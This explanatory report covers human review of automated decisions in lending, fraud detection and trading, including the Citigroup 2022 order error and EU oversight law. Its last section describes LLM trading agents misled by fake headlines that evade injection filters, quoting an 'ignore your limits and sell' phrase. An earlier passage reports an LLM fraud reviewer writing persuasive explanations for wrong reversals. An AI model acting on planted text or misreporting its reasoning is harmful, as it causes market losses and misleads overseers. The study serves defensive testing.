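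Suppose a model is 85 per cent likely to be right about a restaurant's loan application, and a specialist is 95 per cent likely to be. The software should send the application to the specialist if the extra accuracy is worth the cost of the review. On another application, the model is 60 per cent likely to be right and the available reviewer only 55 per cent. A rule that refers the cases where the model is least confident would refer the second application before the first, although only the first would benefit from review.

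Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 that the original training objective was inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data might not lead to the best rule, and proposed a consistent one. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues raise a practical objection to training the two parts together. Joint training makes the model less accurate on the cases it would usually pass on, so if half the reviewers are ill one day, it has to decide the cases it is worst at. Alves and colleagues therefore train the two parts separately, which seems safer for a bank.

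The method also needs records of what reviewers decided and whether they were right. Many earlier versions required every reviewer's opinion on every training case, but a real fraud team usually has only one opinion per case.

### When reviewers are busy

Each case added to the queue delays those behind it. Saketos and colleagues add this delay to the cost of a review, so the software defers less as the queue grows. In the earlier example, suppose each payment already waiting adds 50 cents to the cost of deferring another. With 20 waiting, a review effectively costs $14 and the band shrinks from 2–80 per cent to 7–30 per cent. With 29 waiting, the band disappears and the software decides every new payment itself.

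Their system gets feedback on its accuracy only when it defers a case to a reviewer. If it gets the first few cases of some kind right, it might stop deferring them and never receive the feedback that would show it is often wrong. It therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of its own accuracy. For a run of 1,000 cases, nine correct answers out of ten give an estimate of about 27 per cent, and 90 out of 100 give about 73 per cent. The system defers many cases at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. The method assumes that reviewers are always right, which is a greater problem in lending, where a reviewer can't know whether an applicant will repay.

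Zeimarani and colleagues compared a fixed rule for handling suspicious payments with one that adjusts to the length of the review queue. In Pix, a bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulator any payment not reviewed by then goes through. The fixed rule blocked the most suspicious payments outright and sent the other suspicious ones to analysts. The queue-aware rule never blocked a payment without review, but raised its cut-off for review as the queue grew.

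With six analysts, victims lost 12 per cent of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22 per cent under the queue-aware rule. With three analysts, they lost about 32 and 31 per cent, which is too close to tell apart. At that staffing level, 77 per cent of the fixed rule's alerts expired without review, compared with 12 per cent of the queue-aware rule's. Blocking the clearest frauds automatically saved analysts' time, and adjusting to the queue made better use of a small team. A bank could do both, but the researchers didn't test the combination.

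### Experiments with simulated fraud analysts

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for testing how to share cases among reviewers. It adds 50 simulated fraud analysts to a million synthetic bank account applications, which are based on anonymised real ones. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the details of the application. Some analysts mostly follow the fraud model's score, some consider only a few details, and some are especially likely to wrongly refuse older applicants.

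The fraud model caught 57.9 per cent of frauds in validation while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest applicants. The researchers counted a wrong refusal as about a nineteenth of the cost of a missed fraud. They tested three ways of using the analysts, each of whom could take only a limited number of cases per batch:

- **Confidence only:** refuse the 5 per cent of applications with the highest scores, send the next highest to random analysts until they are full, and accept the rest.
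- **Case by case:** predict each analyst's errors and give each application to the best analyst who still has room.
- **Whole batch:** use the same predictions to find the best assignment for all the applications in a batch together.

The 300 test scenarios varied the batch size, the share of applications that analysts could review, the number of absent analysts and the kinds of analyst on the team. The table shows the range of average costs, with each missed fraud counted as 1. The model alone had a cost of 918.

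| Analysts available | Confidence only | Case by case | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 746–768 | 773–790 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 757–782 | 773–788 |
| Follow the model | 813–816 | 873–905 | 783–810 |
| Use few details | 752–766 | 738–770 | 737–755 |
| Biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 708–726 | 682–714 |

Deferral cut costs by between 1 and 26 per cent in every scenario shown. But with a mixed team, random assignment based on the model's score beat both methods that tried to predict who would do best. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to learn how each analyst handled them. The predictions helped more when the analysts followed simpler patterns.

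In 2024 Alves and colleagues tested an improved version, DeCCaF, which trains one model to predict the whole team's errors and needs only one analyst's opinion per case. A solver then assigns each batch of cases within the analysts' limits. The test used nine simulated analysts and six scenarios with different costs and alert rates, each in 25 variations. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average. In one central scenario, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the model alone, 4.0 for random assignment, 3.63 for an earlier learning-to-defer method and 3.4 for DeCCaF.

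DeCCaF did significantly better than the earlier method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where wrong refusals carried the smallest penalty, it was not clearly better than random assignment. The study left out the confidence-only method that had performed best in 2023. Analysts and the model each had to take about a tenth of the alerts, so the experiment mainly shows how to match cases to people and provides less evidence about which cases should go to people at all.

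A firm that adopts such a system may also distort its own performance data. If the software gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, her error rate will rise and she may look worse than her colleagues. The researchers suggest periodically assigning some cases at random, which allows a fair comparison and gives the software new data on how everyone performs.

Later work suggests that the best choice of method depends even more on circumstances. Alves, Leitão and colleagues, in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, expanded the FiFAR research and found that the ranking of methods varied significantly with the analysts available. They also report that their simulated analysts resemble real experts in consistency and in how often they agree with one another. Changes in the data can also make a learned deferral rule unreliable. Pearson, Alves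 and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, address this problem with software that switches between deferral policies based on its level of uncertainty and that outperformed the leading alternatives in fraud tests.

Other methods allow for a reviewer's ability to be unknown or to change over time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns each reviewer's strengths during operation while respecting their long-run workload limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates a reviewer who makes more mistakes when tired. Before relying on any of these methods, a bank should test it on its own reviewers' past decisions and compare it with the confidence-only rule.

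### Rules based on amount and reversibility

A firm can also send cases to a person when the possible loss is large, whatever the model's confidence. The cut-off for automatic approval, r ÷ L (the review cost divided by the possible loss), falls as the possible loss rises. If a review costs $4, the chance of fraud must be below 2 per cent to approve a $200 payment automatically, and below 0.01 per cent for a $40,000 payment. Few models can reliably distinguish a 0.01 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance.

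This suggests a way to set the amount. If a bank does not trust any estimate below 0.1 per cent, it should treat 0.1 per cent as the minimum and review every payment on which it could lose more than $4 ÷ 0.001, or $4,000. If it could usually recover 90 per cent of the money, the limit would be $40,000. The band disappears for very small payments. For a $5 payment, with a wrong refusal still costing $20, a review never saves more than the $4 it costs.

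Pix payments are nearly irreversible. In 2025, Brazil's official recovery process returned only 9 per cent of the money in accepted fraud claims, according to Zeimarani and colleagues. Brazilian rules cap transfers from personal accounts at R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., unless the customer has raised the limit. The cap blocks payments instead of deferring them, but like an escalation rule, it depends on the amount and works even if the fraud model has failed.

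Rules that send a payment to a reviewer when it exceeds a set amount are easy to explain and audit, and a firm can predict roughly how many reviews they will cause. But a thief can avoid them by splitting a payment, so the limit should also apply to the running total. Using the amount alone also sends every honest house purchase to a reviewer and lets an obvious $300 fraud through. Banks should therefore send a case to a reviewer if either the amount or the estimated risk is high enough.

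Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes escalation thresholds based on both the amount of money and the level of risk, but leaves the exact values to be set by later work and according to each firm's appetite for risk. Dai and colleagues add that each warning signal should have a planned response and a named person responsible for escalation. Without that person, a large payment can be left waiting for a department's approval because everyone there assumes someone else will handle it.

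### Who has to wait

Deferral can treat two groups differently even when they are equally likely to repay. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would default. People in the first group have long credit records, so the model can separate 900 with a 1 per cent chance of default from 100 with a 91 per cent chance. People in the second group have thin records, perhaps because they are young or recently arrived in the country, and the model gives each of them a 10 per cent chance. If the software defers cases between 2 and 80 per cent, it decides every case in the first group immediately and sends everyone in the second to a reviewer.

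If the reviewers are accurate, the second group gets good decisions but waits longer. Some applicants may lose a flat or a car in the meantime, or give up when a reviewer asks for more documents. If the reviewers are biased, the second group also bears all of that bias.

The FiFAR experiments give some evidence on wrong refusals, but not on waiting times. The fraud model alone wrongly refused applicants in one age group about three times as often as in the other, and models trained on this data tend to flag more honest applicants aged 50 or over. Adding a mixed team of analysts under the confidence-only rule raised the ratio slightly, to about 3.4. When all the analysts were biased against older applicants, the ratio rose to between 4.3 and 5.3, even though total costs fell. The whole-batch method reduced the ratio to about 2.7 in some tests with a mixed team. Alves and colleagues think the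 method had learned that analysts made more mistakes with older applicants. The analysts were simulated and the researchers chose their biases, so the results show that these effects are possible but not how common they are.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines the related question of what the reviewer should see. Under selective abstention, the software withholds its uncertain predictions from the reviewer. Under selective friction, it shows those predictions with a prominent warning that slows the decision. The paper cites research in which abstention worsened disparities between groups. Withholding a prediction leaves the reviewer with less information about the people whose records already contain little.

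None of these studies followed real loan applicants, so they don't measure how long people with thin records wait or how many withdraw. Lenders could find out by recording, for each group, the share of applications they defer, the waiting time and the final decision. Suppose a lender defers 40 per cent of applicants with thin records and eventually approves 95 per cent of them, and those borrowers repay as often as others. In that case, most of the reviews only caused delay. The lender could look for better evidence, such as rent payments, or immediately approve a smaller loan and have a person review the remaining amount. A smaller loan reduces L, so the lender can approve it with less certainty.

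## What people do with the cases they receive

A rule for choosing which cases people receive is useful only if those people notice the important ones, judge them well and act in time. On 2 May 2022, software at Citigroup's London trading business produced more than 1,200 warnings about one mistaken order, and none of them led anyone to cancel it.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Two UK regulators investigated the order. Their accounts are in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

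A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. One of the tools for building such an order was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system. The screen had separate boxes for the order's value and the number of index units to sell, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software built an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

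The trader checked the total, but the box showing it relied on a price feed that was down. The software used −1 in place of the missing price, so the box showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard limits had produced 65 of the 711, and soft limits the rest. The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list. A second window showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

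| What happened to the order | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected more | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended more during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed active until the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

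The algorithm sold so little of the total because it was spreading the sales over the day. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen, expecting a position of about $1.1 billion, and found one of minus $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10, about 15 minutes after entering it. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

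### Limits, display, ranking and staffing

| Kind of failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Limits | No hard limit on the order's total value; a limit of $2 billion for each share; a price-movement limit that staff had raised from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020 and not reviewed since |
| Display | A false total; 711 warnings in a window that showed 18; one button to override every soft limit |
| Ranking | The warning about the total at the bottom of the list; a monitoring system that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts |
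| Staffing | The usual monitoring team on leave; a post that had been vacant for a year; a covering team that did not escalate 284 alerts |

The lack of a hard limit on an order's total value in London mattered most. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have rejected the whole order without anyone having to read a warning.

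The display made careful reading unrealistic. Reading 711 warnings at five seconds each takes 59 minutes. London had a soft limit of $100 million on the total, but the price feed was down, so its warning showed only that the software could not find the value. The limit let the order through, but a limit should block an order when it can't calculate the number it is supposed to check.

Traders also had reason to treat the window as routine. In November 2020 another trader on the desk had closed a warning about price limits, explaining that it often appeared because of data problems. That warning was about a real software fault, though the loss was minor. Three months earlier, Citigroup's auditors had reported that managers did not monitor whether traders overrode soft limits appropriately. Still, a clearer list might not have been enough, because the second window plainly showed $196 billion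 and the trader accepted that too.

Unranked alerts had already contributed to a loss at Citigroup in May 2018. The bank tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client in a closing auction, and the exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring software didn't rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff handled them in the order they arrived. They resubmitted part of the buy order but didn't see the alert about the sell order until the auction had closed. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back.

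In 2022 the team that normally watched the desk's orders handed over to another team at 08:48, six minutes before the mistake. The covering team, which usually monitored clients' orders, received 284 alerts within six seconds, each for an order above $25 million. As the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions and searched the news for the cause, but did not at first connect the fall to Citigroup. A separate risk team, whose system had filtered out most of the suspensions, e-mailed the covering team at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

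The trading system's automatic suspensions stopped $163 billion of orders without anyone having to act. The 284 alerts about $189 billion of orders only provided information, so those orders went ahead when nobody responded.

### When cases arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose a bank has 12 reviewers who each handle 10 cases an hour, for a total of 120. If the detector flags 150 payments an hour, the backlog grows by 30 an hour and reaches 240 cases after eight hours. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a payment flagged at the end of the shift will wait two hours, even if the team keeps working.

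A bank can stop less fraud with a more sensitive detector if it flags more payments than reviewers can check. Suppose a detector flags 150 payments an hour, 12 of them fraudulent, reviewers never make mistakes, and the bank releases any payment that nobody has reviewed by a deadline. If reviewers can check 120 payments an hour, they reach 80 per cent of those flagged and stop about 77 frauds in eight hours. If the bank raises the threshold so that the detector flags 115 payments an hour, including 11 frauds, reviewers check them all and stop 88 frauds in the same time. The bank should choose the threshold and the size of the team together.

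Fifteen reviewers could handle 150 flags an hour on average, but a queue would still build whenever flags arrived in a burst, so the bank needs some spare capacity. It could instead ask its 12 reviewers to work faster, but they would have to cut the time per case from 6 minutes to 4.8 and might no longer have time to phone the customer. Arithmetic like this helps explain why the Bank of England doubts that people can review every action an LLM agent takes.

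False alarms also do harm by changing how people respond to real ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for security flaws, summarises research which found that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid, while too much trust leads them to follow wrong advice or miss problems the aid did not flag. A bank that sends its analysts too many weak alerts may therefore lose the benefit of its strong ones.

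### Whether reviewers correct automated decisions

A reviewer can correct wrong decisions and spoil right ones. Let e be the share of automated decisions that are wrong, a the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and b the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × a > (1 − e) × b

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of wrong decisions and reverses 10 per cent of right ones. In 1,000 routine cases with an error rate of 7 per cent, she corrects 28 wrong decisions and reverses 93 right ones, so her review adds 65 errors overall. In 1,000 doubtful cases with an error rate of 40 per cent, she corrects 160 and reverses 60, which leaves 100 fewer errors.

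*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured how accurately people check debt claims with and without software. In a default judgment, a court orders a debtor to pay because the debtor has not responded to the claim, so someone has to check that the creditor's documents are in order. The table shows the share of checks people got right in each condition.

| Check | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
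|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit for suing | 88% | 78% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 95% | 86% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 92% | 85% | 89% |
| Who has owned the debt | 93% | 88% | 92% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 98% | 95% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Request matches the complaint | 91% | 90% | 93% |

People using the software were more accurate than people without it on every check, but more accurate than the software alone on only one. When the software's advice was wrong, people who saw it generally did slightly worse than people who hadn't. A court may still want a person to make the decision, even where that doesn't improve accuracy.

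Reviewers can also ignore good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. In the lending version, the borrower received a sum that tripled in value and decided how much to return, and the professional's pay depended on the repayment. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

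Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model. But even when the model rated an applicant two grades higher, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, and they earned no more than those without advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. Without advice, they had favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The stakes were only a few euros and participants had no real loan file, so actual lenders might behave differently. But the experiment shows that people can reject much of a model's useful advice and still adopt its bias.

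Instructions may improve reviewers' decisions. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when he encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. Reviewers also need information that the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a financial technology company's records of small-business loans and found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more soft information, such as an impression of the owner, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

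Pay can discourage scrutiny too. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants decide on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions. Participants were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Paying reviewers only for repaid loans may therefore discourage them from looking for discrimination.

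Overriding a model more often can make lending less fair. Sargeant and colleagues describe a case in which a model tentatively rates an applicant as low risk and the human lender refuses the loan anyway. If lenders do this more often to people from a protected group, that group is worse off than if the model had decided alone.

Some firms might use an LLM agent as the reviewer. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested one on 60 fraud cases. The agent was right in 39, while applying a 50 per cent cut-off to the original fraud score was right in 43. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the agent often wrote a coherent explanation for changing a correct decision to a wrong one, so a persuasive case file is weak evidence that a fraud decision is right. The paper then tested a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent contradicted a confident score. The rule picked out two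 cases, both of which the agent had got wrong, and missed its other 19 errors.

### What an alert should contain

An alert should begin with the fact most likely to change the reader's mind. Citigroup's software could have shown one line instead of 711: "This order would sell $444 billion of shares, more than 4,000 times your desk's warning level." The alert should then give the reason for it, the evidence, the time left to act and what will happen if nobody does. Warnings with a common cause belong in one alert, with the details available underneath. A note about any missing data belongs at the top.

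For a suspicious payment, the evidence might be that the customer has never paid this account, the account is three days old and the customer was on the phone while making the transfer. A reviewer can check each of these. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

The same research found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. A bank could show the analyst the evidence, record their judgement and then reveal the model's. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for cases where a lot of money is at stake. It is less useful for a trader who has just entered an order and already believes it is right. Asking that trader to retype the order's total value might work better, because the total on the screen would have to match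 the one the trader intended.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked non-experts to rate how likely they were to approve a loan, then showed them a model's estimate of the chance of repayment and let them revise their answer. Making the estimates accurate did not by itself bring people's decisions closer to the estimates. Also adjusting them for the way people misjudge probabilities did bring decisions closer, although participants reported no more trust in the model. Under the formula the researchers used, a 5 per cent chance feels like about 11 per cent, so an analyst might block too many low-risk payments.

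It seems better for a bank to show the true probability next to the recommended action and the cost of each mistake than to show an adjusted number. Analysts who compared the adjusted number with actual outcomes would find it wrong.

### Ranking the queue

Reviewers should start with the cases where a minute of their time prevents the most loss. A simple ranking score is

chance of fraud × amount × share still preventable ÷ minutes needed

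| Payment | Chance of fraud | Share still preventable | Review time | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000, on hold | 2% | 100% | 10 minutes | $80 |
| $200, on hold | 60% | 100% | 2 minutes | $60 |
| $5,000, already sent | 30% | 16% | 10 minutes | $24 |

Suppose a reviewer has two held payments, one for $200 and one for $40,000 with a lower fraud score. A queue sorted by fraud score would put the $40,000 payment last, and one sorted by amount would put the $200 payment last. The order should also depend on when the holds expire. If the hold on the $200 payment expires in three minutes and the hold on the $40,000 payment expires in an hour, the reviewer should take the $200 payment first, because there will still be time to review the other.

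Ranking is safer than filtering because low-ranked cases stay visible. Citigroup's risk team saw eight suspensions when there had been 234, and the full count was the clearest sign of trouble. A filter that hides repeated alerts should show how many it has hidden and their total value. Reviewers should also check a few random cases from the bottom of the queue, because errors in the ranking would otherwise go unnoticed.

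### If nobody answers

Every alert needs a default action in case nobody responds in time. For a large order, the software might suspend trading after 60 seconds. For a $30 card purchase, approving it is probably better than keeping the customer waiting at the till. A bank can compare the expected cost of each default using the same estimates that helped it decide whether the case needed review.

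The software should ask the person responsible for an alert to accept it, and pass it to someone else if that person does not. Citigroup's risk team waited four hours before following up its e-mail. By then, much of the order would have been executed if the trader had not noticed.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes, or about $100 million a minute. If the covering team had cancelled the order after two minutes, the bank would have sold about $200 million and, assuming losses were proportional to sales, lost roughly $7 million instead of $48 million. The actual saving might have been smaller because prices fell fastest at the start.

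The person who receives an alert also needs the power to stop the action without permission from whoever started it. A covering team needs the same power as the team it replaces, and practice in using it. Formal power may not be enough. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after the experiment put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A firm should write down when it expects an override, and should not penalise a reviewer for a reasonable halt that turns out to be unnecessary.

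### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. It exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from that category, and scoring companies for business loans does not fall within it either. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In credit scoring, the loan officer must be able to:

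- understand the model's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the score correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the lender must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in the same list. If a private lender is already using a system on that date, the duties will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a model in November 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design could avoid Article 14 for years.

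The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves it unaffected. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on explicit consent, but in both cases a loan applicant can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

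### Whether these duties secure effective review

The experiment in Italy and Germany partly tests Article 14, because its participants had much of what the article asks for. The researchers told those using the generic model that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade, and participants could reject any recommendation. The model's bias still affected their choices. Real loan officers would have more training and more at stake, but the result suggests that a warning and the option to override are not enough to keep a model's bias out of people's decisions.

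Article 14 also sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no minimum time per case. A lender could give a well-trained officer full authority to reverse decisions and then send her 400 applications a day, which would leave her 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

The GDPR right is weak in a different way, because it depends on applicants asking for a review. Suppose a lender automatically refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. If 2 per cent of all refused applicants ask for a review, and those wrongly refused are no more likely to ask than the rest, reviewers will see only ten of the 500 errors, and even perfect reviewers would leave the other 490 uncorrected. The right can help an individual who knows about it, but it is a poor way to find a fault in the model.

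While the AI Act was still a draft, Walter (2023) argued that people should oversee AI only where there is proof that this prevents harm in that particular use. The standard is demanding, but a lender can test for it by adding past cases with known outcomes to the review queue, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one. The results give both a and b in the formula above. Small tests are imprecise. If reviewers correct 20 of 50 planted errors, their true correction rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 54 per cent. For loans, the known outcomes also come only from applicants the lender accepted, so the test is less informative about wrongful refusals. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 requires lenders to measure how many errors their reviewers correct.

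## Halting LLM agents that trade and pay

An LLM agent chooses its actions by reading text and reasoning in words, so it has weaknesses that older trading algorithms don't. It is slow, false text can mislead it, and many customers may run agents that react to the same text in the same way. Wang and Saxena reviewed published designs for trading agents, tested how three models respond to false news, and simulated a market to find out which halts would limit the damage.

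### How LLM agents differ from older algorithms

TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, passes each decision through several LLM roles, including analysts, a trader and a risk team. Even its fastest configuration took more than four minutes per decision, while conventional trading algorithms usually respond within a tenth of a second. If an agent this slow has to decide for itself whether to stop, it does so four minutes late and based on old prices.

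Conventional algorithms mostly use numerical data, and a firm can check a price against a second feed. LLM agents also read news and social media, where anyone can plant a false report. Some security filters scan for hidden instructions, such as "ignore your limits and sell", but a fake headline contains no instruction, so it gets through them. An attacker who has bet against the stock profits if agents act on the headline.

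Agents are also likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. Of the 15 designs Wang and Saxena reviewed, 14 read news and 12 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Wang and Saxena cite research on more than 350 LLMs which found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

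### Halts missing from published designs

The 15 designs came from 127 candidate papers. Two experts rated each design on nine measures, four of which concerned crashes: foreseeing them, reacting quickly, containing losses and recovering. No design earned full credit on any of those four, and designs received no credit in 39 of the 60 crash ratings. No paper described a halt that works without waiting for the LLM, and none described a design that both records where each news item came from and requires a second source to confirm it.

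Seven of the designs had released code, which Wang and Saxena audited with an LLM's help. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its code contains neither. Two of the releases, ContestTrade and FinRobot, run model-written code directly on the user's computer, so a malicious headline could lead the model to write harmful code that then runs there.

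These are research prototypes, and none of the released code can send an order. Anyone who connects it to a brokerage account could add limits, and in the US the broker's own checks under Rule 15c3-5 apply whatever software produced the order. But those checks would probably pass an order to sell 300 shares, because the danger comes from how many agents send one. Wang and Saxena did not test commercial products. They cite a survey of 230 US banking professionals, which found that 72 per cent of banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

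### How three models reacted to false news

The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a holding of 300 shares and asked each to buy, sell or hold. They varied the stock, the price change over the last five minutes (from −6 to +6 per cent) and whether the holding was losing money. Half of the cases included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. They collected 324 answers from each model. The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, including a fake press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

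The table shows how often each model sold.

| False report | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented accounting investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the hacked Associated Press account, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

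When the models sold on the invented investigation, they sold all or nearly all their shares. Luna was more careful with the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes, and nearly all its replies said the report needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release, so an operator can't rely on that caution.

The researchers had changed one detail in the Associated Press tweet, replacing "Barack Obama" with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time, and in most of its other replies it named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It had probably learned about the incident in training. A test that uses famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look much better at spotting new ones than it is.

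The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had just dropped by 6 per cent and its holding was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its holding was already losing money. A population of DeepSeek agents could therefore deepen a crash that something else had started.

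### How a few hundred agents crash a simulated market

The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100 a share, for an hour. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Each agent holds 300 shares and buys or sells as often as the real model did in the tests. The agents each make a decision every four minutes, at staggered times.

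The value traders' buying gives a rough way to predict how far the price will fall:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

| Shock | Shares sold | Time | Rough fall | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sale by another trader | 120,000 | 10 minutes | $2.50 | $2.60 |
| Larger, faster sale, like the one in 2010 | 220,000 | 5 minutes | $9.20 | $9.20 |
| 400 agents after a fake headline | 112,000 | 4 minutes | $5.80 | $9.60 |

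The rough figures are not from the study, but they illustrate the effect of selling quickly. The agents sold fewer shares than the first trader but caused a much larger price fall because they sold within four minutes. The price also fell further than the formula predicts, probably because some of the agents' 300-share orders arrived in bunches.

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 per cent. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1 per cent. With DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 agents, 30 per cent with 150 and 92 per cent with 200. With each of the three models, every run with 300 or more agents had a flash crash. The price then recovered, but in runs with 400 agents, the agents' owners ended up 5.2 per cent worse off than if they had held their shares.

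DeepSeek agents also did harm when there was no false news. With 400 of them, the large sale lowered the price by 6.7 per cent instead of 2.6, and the 2010-style crash deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the 2010-style crash deepened further, to 35.9 per cent.

### Which halts worked

Wang and Saxena tested three controls outside the model. A freeze blocks all agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price drops unusually far within 60 seconds. Hard limits cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of a full position. A corroboration rule stops an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. They also tested a version of Limit Up-Limit Down, the US trading pause for single stocks.

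The table shows the mean deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Large sale | 2010-style crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

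The freeze was the best single control because it worked against all three shocks. It triggered at the first sharp fall and blocked the orders that agents were still preparing. The agents' slowness helped here, because most hadn't sold by then.

The exchange pause did not trigger in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over four minutes, so the five-minute average price that sets the pause's band fell along with the market price.

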